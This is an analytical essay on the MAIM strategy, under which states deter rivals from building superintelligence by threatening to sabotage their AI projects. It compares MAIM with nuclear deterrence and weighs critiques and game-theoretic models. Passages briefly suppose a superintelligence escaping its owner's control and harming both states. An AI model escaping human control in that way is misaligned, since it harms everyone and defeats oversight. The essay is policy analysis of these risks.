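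Sabotage could prevent a monopoly on superintelligence even if the threat of sabotage failed to deter a government from pursuing one. If the government pressed on, its rivals could still wreck the project.

Attacking datacentres had been proposed before MAIM. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), an article for TIME, called for international agreements to cap the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, wanted the signatories to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". His cap would have bound every government, including those enforcing it, and he insisted that nobody should present the matter as a conflict between nations. MAIM assumes such a conflict and can begin without a treaty.

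### A description or a recommendation?

Hendrycks and colleagues make two claims that need separate support. One is that MAIM is already the default, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and states have good reason to do it. The other is that governments should preserve this situation and make it safer.

They have been inconsistent about the first claim. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, written the same week, they expected that MAIM "will become the default regime" once nations recognized it. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was not saying China already thought this way. Hendrycks and Khoja later described the default as "unstructured preemption", which MAIM's recommendations would turn into something more stable.

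Like MAIM, MAD can mean either a condition or a doctrine. If MAIM means only that the leading AI projects are vulnerable, it may well describe the present. But deterrence depends on what the other side expects, so a threat cannot deter a government that has never considered it.

Mutual vulnerability may also be less durable under MAIM than under nuclear deterrence. Jervis thought that no policy could remove mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that states could make their AI projects less vulnerable if they tried hard enough, so it recommends measures to keep them vulnerable.

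### What the safeguards borrow

The first of these measures follows the ABM Treaty, which left each country's population exposed so that the other side's threat to retaliate would keep working. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to refrain from fortifying their AI projects so that the threat of sabotage keeps working.

But the treaty let a country defend its missiles and restricted the defence of its cities, whereas MAIM tries to protect cities by leaving AI projects exposed to attack. In Schelling's terms, an advanced AI project is like an unprotected missile. A rival can destroy it by acting first, so its owner may want to use it before that happens.

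Wohlstetter proposed protecting exposed weapons. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War, but want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks doubts that this is practical. He told Frazier and colleagues that security good enough to keep out a superpower would take many years and make the companies lose much of their workforce.

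A second measure is to build datacentres in remote places, so that an attack on one would not cut off a city's electricity. Hendrycks compares this to "city avoidance", the idea behind McNamara's 1962 "No Cities" speech. MAIM therefore combines the mutual vulnerability of the ABM Treaty with a threat to destroy the rival's project while sparing its people. That threat has more in common with counterforce, an older and competing doctrine, than with assured destruction.

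Hendrycks also wants states to let each other inspect their AI projects, and cites the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over its members' territory. The precedent is weaker than it sounds, because governments signed the treaty in 1992, after the Cold War had ended. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly checked arms agreements by satellite, which worked because silos are large and don't move. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. An inspector could count the chips in a building without learning whether the AI running on them was designing its successor. Hendrycks and Khoja propose AI-assisted inspections and ways to verify where chips are, and they think states will accept such measures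 only under pressure from deterrence.

Finally, the strategy borrows from nuclear nonproliferation. The TIME essay recommends treating AI chips "more like uranium", with records of where they go, built-in limits on what the most advanced ones can do, and powers to shut down smuggling. This part of the strategy deals with terrorists and other rogue actors, so it could succeed even if MAIM failed. It is difficult because AI has far more ordinary uses than uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) treats this as a main difference between the two fields, since AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is a general-purpose technology.

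### Acting before the harm

Hendrycks and Khoja call the comparison with MAD a "pedagogical parallel" and say that the case for MAIM rests on features of AI. That is fair to the core argument, which would make sense to someone who had never heard of MAD. It is less fair to the safeguards, which get much of their appeal from the belief that similar ones kept the superpowers at peace. The two systems of deterrence also differ in how they are supposed to work:

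| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that may soon give one state dominance |
| What the response destroys | The attacker's society | The AI project, and on the highest rungs other targets too |
| What the response achieves if deterrence has failed | Perhaps nothing | It may still prevent the harm |
| Whether deterrence depends on knowing who attacked | Yes | No, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |
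| How long the arrangement should last | No planned end | "Some years" |

MAIM largely avoids Kavka and Gauthier's puzzle about carrying out a nuclear threat after it has failed to deter. If a rival ignored the threat of sabotage, a government would still have a good reason to carry it out, because disabling the rival's AI project could prevent the disaster. The moral problem is also smaller, at least on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, where few people need to be hurt.

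MAIM's drawback is that a government has to act on a forecast. A state with secure nuclear forces can wait and check a warning. Under MAIM, waiting may mean losing the chance to act, since a finished superintelligence might help its owner block sabotage. A government with ambiguous intelligence about a rival's datacentre would be closer to the position of the captain of B-59 than to that of Stanislav Petrov.

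*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and a co-author, argues that MAIM lacks MAD's reliable retaliation and clear attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never find out who was responsible. This holds when the sabotage is meant to make a project fail. But they also want states to use the early rungs of the escalation ladder to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A rival would not recognize an anonymous attack that looks like a technical fault as a warning, so sabotage used for this purpose needs to be attributable.

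Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to last only until states can move to a system that they can verify better. This answers one of Brennan's complaints about MAD, that its supporters wanted to enshrine it instead of looking for a way out. Hendrycks suggested in the interview that states might eventually accept a superintelligence project that several of them ran together, or whose benefits they shared. A short arrangement also carries less total risk than a long one with the same annual risk. At 1 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe over five years is about 5 percent. But there is no particular reason to expect the annual risk to be the same, and a state that knows the restraint will end has a reason to prepare for that day.

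### Denial or preventive war?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) classifies MAIM as deterrence by denial because its central threat is to make a rival's AI project fail. But the top of MAIM's escalation ladder is deterrence by punishment, since attacks on targets unrelated to AI would hurt the rival without stopping its research.

This classification is sensible, but it leaves out how the denial happens. A defender usually makes an attack harder by strengthening its own side, as in MIRI's example of arming an ally against invasion. The weapons are used only if the other state invades, and a defender who misjudged that state's intentions has only wasted some money. MAIM makes a project fail by attacking it inside another country, and a mistaken attack may start a conflict.

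Strategists distinguish preemption, which means striking an enemy that is about to attack, from prevention, which means striking to stop it from becoming more powerful later. The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* refers to "preventive sabotage", while the TIME essay refers to both preemptive sabotage and retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja settle on preemption, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

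Prevention is the more accurate term, because an unfinished superintelligence cannot attack anyone and its builders may not have decided what to do with it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. This is plausible if the rival has announced such a bid, but much less so if it says it wants new medicines and economic growth, because the same project could serve either purpose.

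The Iranian comparison also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is the risk of nuclear retaliation. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both do. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that a government might still risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

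Other researchers treat the whole subject as preventive war. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, analyse the AI race with a framework for preventive war, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, offers mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threatening such a war. The label seems right for missile strikes on datacentres but too strong for covert sabotage, since states already carry out cyberattacks on one another without going to war. Hendrycks thinks that physical strikes would be "pretty needless", so whether the label fits depends largely on whether less escalatory sabotage would be enough.

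### Why a worse catastrophe might not deter

MAD relies on the idea that a more terrible war is a better deterrent. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this idea fails in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do all human cognitive tasks at superhuman speed.

He begins with a nuclear first strike. Let *V* be the value of winning, *I* the cost of acting, *D* the cost of a nuclear war and *p* the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If waiting preserves the peace and is worth zero, striking pays only when *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* is greater than zero. The prize must therefore be worth more than

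(*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*.

With *I* = 1 and *p* = 0.1, increasing the loss from war from 100 to 1,000 raises the threshold from 910 to 9,010.

In the AI race, *p* is the chance that the new system is safe and *D* is the cost to each state if it is not. The state that deploys first can expect *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*. The state that waits gets none of the prize but suffers the same catastrophe if its rival's system is unsafe, so it can expect −(1 − *p*)*D*. The expected cost of catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when the state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*p* (10 in this example), however large *D* is.

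Tan calls the result a "suicide region". If the prize is worth 100 and the catastrophe is a loss of 100, a state that deploys expects to lose 81. It deploys anyway, because it would expect to lose 90 by letting its rival go first. A worse catastrophe only widens the range of prizes for which this happens.

It can even speed up the race if each state thinks its own engineers are more careful than its rival's. If a state thinks it has a 10 percent chance of building a safe system and its rival has a 9.5 percent chance, its threshold falls from 10 to 5 when *D* is 100, and to zero when *D* is 200.

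The contrast with nuclear weapons comes entirely from Tan's assumptions about waiting. If a state in the AI race could count on its rival to wait as well, its threshold would match the nuclear one, 910 or 9,010. And if nuclear powers expect to be attacked, the scale of the war can stop affecting their threshold too. In the earlier example of two states with exposed missiles, multiplying the costs of striking first and of being struck first by ten leaves the 20 percent threshold unchanged. Tan acknowledges a related result from RAND, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the states have not yet started racing and fear an unsafe AI more than they value being first.

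In his model, a state can deploy or follow, but it cannot stop its rival by sabotage or any other means. The model shows that fear of a shared disaster may fail to restrain a race, which is a reason to want something like MAIM. Because it leaves out sabotage, it does not show whether MAIM would work.

As a simple extension of the model, suppose that each state has a 90 percent chance of disabling the other's project before deployment, and that a successful attack leaves nobody with AGI. The first state to try now wins the prize only a tenth as often, so its threshold rises from 10 to 100. At 99 percent, it rises to 1,000. Sabotage also makes waiting much safer, as second-strike forces did in the nuclear standoff. When *D* is 100, it cuts the expected loss of the state that holds back from 90 to 0.9.

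But *D* still cancels out, because a successful attack spares both states the catastrophe. Tan shows that a penalty on the leader alone does not cancel, and has in mind a regulator that holds a large deposit from whoever deploys. In the example, a penalty of 100 for deploying an unsafe system would raise the threshold to 910, the same as in the nuclear case. A rival state has no such deposit to confiscate. To impose a comparable penalty, it would have to threaten something the leader values besides the project, which means moving up to the rungs where MAIM becomes deterrence by punishment.

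## Would the threat of sabotage stop a state from building superintelligence?

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, listed seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and found that MAIM clearly meets none of them. Hendrycks and Khoja objected that these are conditions for retaliation, whereas sabotage comes before the harm. That is a fair answer to some of the list, but preventive sabotage still needs the rest:

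| What made MAD work | Wildeford and Delaney on MAIM | Does sabotage need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line | Absent, because AI progress is gradual | Yes, at least roughly |
| Each side can see an attack coming | Absent, because a state could hide a project or misjudge one | Yes |
| The victim knows who attacked | Absent | Only when the sabotage serves as a warning |
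| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Uncertain | No, if the saboteur acts early enough |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Uncertain, because the owner could rebuild or move the project | Yes |
| Weapons stay under their owner's control | Doubtful | No, since this danger is a reason for sabotage |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Not yet | Yes |

### Could a rival see the danger in time?

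A government can count a rival's chips and datacentres much more easily than it can detect a better algorithm. Jason Ross Arnold gives an example in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it had needed much less money and hardware than American models. Arnold thinks that a government watching mainly hardware might sabotage a stockpile of chips meant for an ordinary cloud service, or overlook a new design that takes its rival most of the way to superintelligence.

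Even good spies will raise many false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose a country has 50 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for superintelligence. Its rival's spies recognise a dangerous project 90 percent of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 5 percent of the time. On average they flag 0.9 dangerous projects and 2.45 harmless ones, so only about 27 percent of the flagged projects are dangerous.

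Wildeford and Delaney also worry that the leader could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay on MAIM, adds the worry that an intelligence recursion might run too fast for anyone to notice and interrupt it. A company could get close to automating AI research without aiming to, because a model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, and its developers cannot predict by how much.

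Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test how devastating the attack would have to be. They add that, according to most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it.

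The months-to-years estimate, if correct, answers Abecassis's worry about speed. But the comparison with infrastructure doesn't help much with detection. Everyone would know if the American power grid went down, and only the response would be uncertain. With AI, a rival may not know whether the forbidden act has happened.

Developments in 2026 make gradual progress look like the more serious problem. In October, Rendall and colleagues wrote that AI coding agents had taken on a crucial role in AI engineering, and that this was arguably the early stage of an intelligence explosion. Companies are therefore approaching the red line gradually, and "fully autonomous" research is an awkward place to draw it. Suppose AI does its share of the research almost instantly and humans do the rest at their usual pace. Research then goes 10 times faster when AI does 90 percent of the work, 20 times faster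 at 95 percent and 100 times faster at 99 percent. A company that left the last 1 percent to humans would not have crossed the line, and a foreign spy would struggle to tell 95 percent from 99 percent.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacentres, both of which outsiders can check. States would then have to give up some useful AI as well as dangerous AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier red lines may be necessary and expect inspections to make them enforceable. But *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of sabotage to make states accept inspections. Abecassis points out that this is circular if a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The government would first have to threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary datacentres, and its rival would have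 strong reason to resist that as blackmail.

### Would anyone dare to attack a nuclear power?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would dare to attack even if it detected an American bid for superintelligence, because the United States could deter the attack. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States warned that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a threat of this kind as evidence that vague threats work. But if it works, it should also discourage the more damaging cyberattacks that MAIM might require.

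Mild sabotage avoids most of this problem, since corrupting a training run is much less drastic than blacking out a power grid. But it may not achieve enough. Abecassis notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have. In the war games Abecassis has seen, which he admits are a limited sample, American and Chinese players often sabotage each other's projects, and both sides slow down but neither stops.

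Heavier attacks would do more damage, but threats to carry them out are less credible. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney adds in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (2025) that the United States might be unable to tell whether an incoming Chinese long-range missile was conventional or nuclear, which gives China a reason not to fire one.

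China's most believable threats are therefore the ones least likely to stop the project. To address this, Hendrycks and Khoja would have states start at the bottom of the escalation ladder and show that they are willing to escalate. This could make a threat more credible, much as Schelling's climber makes his threat more credible by edging towards the crevasse. But escalating in steps takes time, and a fast recursion would allow only a few of them.

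How far a government would escalate depends on what it expects to lose. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a very advanced AI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, China's nuclear weapons already protect it from conquest, so it has less reason to risk a war over a datacentre. But Karl Mueller, in the same volume, stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about a technology, which may be wrong. Nuclear weapons also would not protect China from a superintelligence that had escaped American control.

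### Is being sabotaged any worse than stopping?

Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, that a state that halts its project for fear of sabotage loses roughly what it would lose if the sabotage happened. A state deterred by nuclear weapons, by contrast, keeps its cities by not attacking.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, trying to build it costs 5, and giving up leaves the state with nothing. The state should go ahead even if it thinks sabotage is 90 percent likely to succeed, because a 10 percent chance of 100 is worth 10, more than the 5 it spends. It should stop only if the chance of successful sabotage is above 95 percent. Abecassis notes that a cautious government might stop at a lower probability if it was nearly certain to lose a huge investment.

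Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that keeps trying to build superintelligence. The state would have to protect its datacentres with money it could otherwise spend on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They are right about the money, because if protection raised the cost of trying from 5 to 10, the state in the example would give up once sabotage was 90 percent likely to succeed. Their argument about intentions is weaker, because a company has innocent reasons to protect its datacentres, such as preventing theft.

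They suggest a better answer, which is that states should threaten only especially risky methods, such as a recursion. A state that complied could continue slower research led by humans. If that research is worth 30, and sabotage of the risky project would destroy the slower research too, the state should choose the slower route once sabotage is more than 65 percent likely to succeed. This threshold is much easier to meet, but it applies only if the rival can tell the two kinds of research apart.

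### Does MAIM make war more likely?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn that if two governments watch each other for a moment of danger that neither can define, they might end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes a version of Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which each side expects to be attacked as soon as it seems close to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race creates this danger whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments anyway, and a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models. Katzke and Futerman (2024) support the first point in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival,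 a race seems justified but is also more likely to end in a war between great powers.

This shows that the fear would exist without MAIM, but not that MAIM would reduce it. MAIM's supporters want communication and inspections, which should help. They also want governments to prepare attacks and leave their own projects exposed, which in Schelling's model increases the reward for moving first. A fair comparison would be between MAIM and a race in which states try to reassure each other by other means.

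In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios for preventive military action. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This is a difficulty for MAIM, which predicts that the state falling behind will attack. One plausible reason for the finding is that a state with AGI knows what it has to protect and may have better weapons, while a state without it has to act on a guess.

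### How mutual is the vulnerability?

As Delaney notes, China has less computing power for AI than the United States. This gap matters more for MAIM than a gap in weapons does for nuclear deterrence.

A smaller nuclear arsenal can still deter if enough of it would survive an attack, but in AI a rival's lead is itself the threat. Suppose the United States has 10 units of computing power and China has 1. If each destroys 90 percent of the other's, the United States has 1 unit left and China has 0.1, so the United States still has ten times as much. To catch up, China would have to destroy 90 percent of American capacity and lose none of its own. Mutual sabotage could still give states more time to make AI safe, but it would not restore the balance of power.

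The gap also makes the two threats unequal. An American threat to sabotage Chinese datacentres achieves little while China is far from superintelligence, whereas China could gain a lot by slowing the United States down. Arnold thinks American AI companies are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, so China may also find it easier to tell when to act.

But China may not want to slow the Americans down. Mueller suggests that its leaders might let the US get to AGI first, then steal the results and put them to better use. Delaney cautions, however, that stolen models may not make China competitive if it lacks the chips to use them fully.

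If MAIM works at all under these conditions, it would mainly help China restrain the United States, which American leaders have little reason to welcome. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as insisting, in remarks reported in September 2026, that the United States was leading China "and all others" and would continue to do so. Early in 2026, Mazarr thought that neither government seemed to be thinking in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed they could stay ahead. Most reports on official Chinese thinking described a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model.

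### What Delaney's 25 percent means

In December 2025 Delaney combined several of these doubts into one estimate by multiplying three probabilities:

1. He gave a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence.
2. If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will set American AI back by half a year or longer.
3. If both of those things happen, he gave a 60 percent chance that the United States will give way instead of risking a world war.

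The product is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. The probabilities can be multiplied because each one already assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so Delaney doesn't need to assume, as he does, that the three factors are mostly independent. Independence would matter if they were three separate forecasts, because events with probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 percent could all occur together as much as 60 percent of the time, or never, depending on how they are related.

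The factors are related, since China is more likely to attack if it expects the United States to give way. Delaney says this, but it is hard to tell whether his numbers reflect it. If China attacks mainly when it correctly judges that the United States will give way, the third figure should be higher. Raising it to 80 percent would make the product 34 percent.

The definition of the second factor matters more, because it already includes the six-month delay. On Delaney's numbers, the chance of such a delay is therefore 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent, and 25 percent is the chance that the United States also backs down. Even 42 percent leaves out some routes to a delay. One reader of the essay pointed out that China might sabotage American projects just to keep up, without fearing total defeat. The definition also excludes successful deterrence, in which the threat works and China never has to attack.

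The inputs are one person's judgments. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives a result of 15 percent, and raising each by ten gives 39 percent. Another reader thought the first factor was much too high, because senior party officials would find the idea outlandish. On any of these figures, MAIM is a serious possibility but less likely than not, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is already the default.

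### Protection, restraint or a pause

Several RAND researchers take the opposite lesson from the Cold War and want states to make their AI projects harder to destroy. In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller proposed an "AGI Rideout" strategy, which would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop defences against weapons that use AI. They do not aim to win the race or to slow it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds an economic reason for resilience. A country's long-run gain from AI is the benefits minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that copes well with these problems may gain more than one that moves faster.

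Protection has its own weaknesses, as Mueller acknowledged in his 2025 essay. A government has to pay for most of it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Protection also deters less well when attacks are cheap, because a state may then try a cyberattack that will probably fail.

Mazarr would combine resilience with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants better intelligence and enough investment to keep the United States from falling far behind. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to escape retaliation for a first strike, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. He is right about how secure second-strike forces work. But his alternative assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. If research sped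 up suddenly, a frightened government might well break its promise.

The choice between protecting datacentres and leaving them vulnerable depends partly on whether war or loss of control seems more likely. Protecting them gives rivals less reason to start a war, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to stop a project whose owner is losing control of it.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask whether self-interest alone could lead states to hold back. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that its superintelligence escapes control and harms both. A state that pauses moves more slowly, but if it wins, its superintelligence stays under control. A safe victory is worth 1, and *C* is the harm from losing control, measured on the same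 scale.

For two evenly matched states, where losing is worth nothing and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give three ranges:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

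This seems to contradict Tan's result that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. The results differ because a waiting state can never win in Tan's model, so waiting does nothing to reduce the risk. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a cautious state may still build superintelligence first and do so safely, so pausing while its rival races cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12 percent.

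Roussel and colleagues call the pause a moratorium, but even when both states pause, one of them ends up with a safe superintelligence. The model therefore shows when states might slow down for safety, but not when they would give up building superintelligence.

Sabotage could be most useful when both states would like to pause but neither trusts the other. Pausing would require less trust if each could disable the other's project if it cheated. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly describe deterrence as a route to enforceable agreements.

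In an unequal race, the weaker state may be the one that needs deterring. If the leader would win 90 percent of the time when both states make the same choice, then at *C* = 2 the leader pauses whatever the weaker state does, and the weaker state races to catch up. The leader's threat of sabotage would then matter more than the weaker state's, provided that the leader could detect the cheating.
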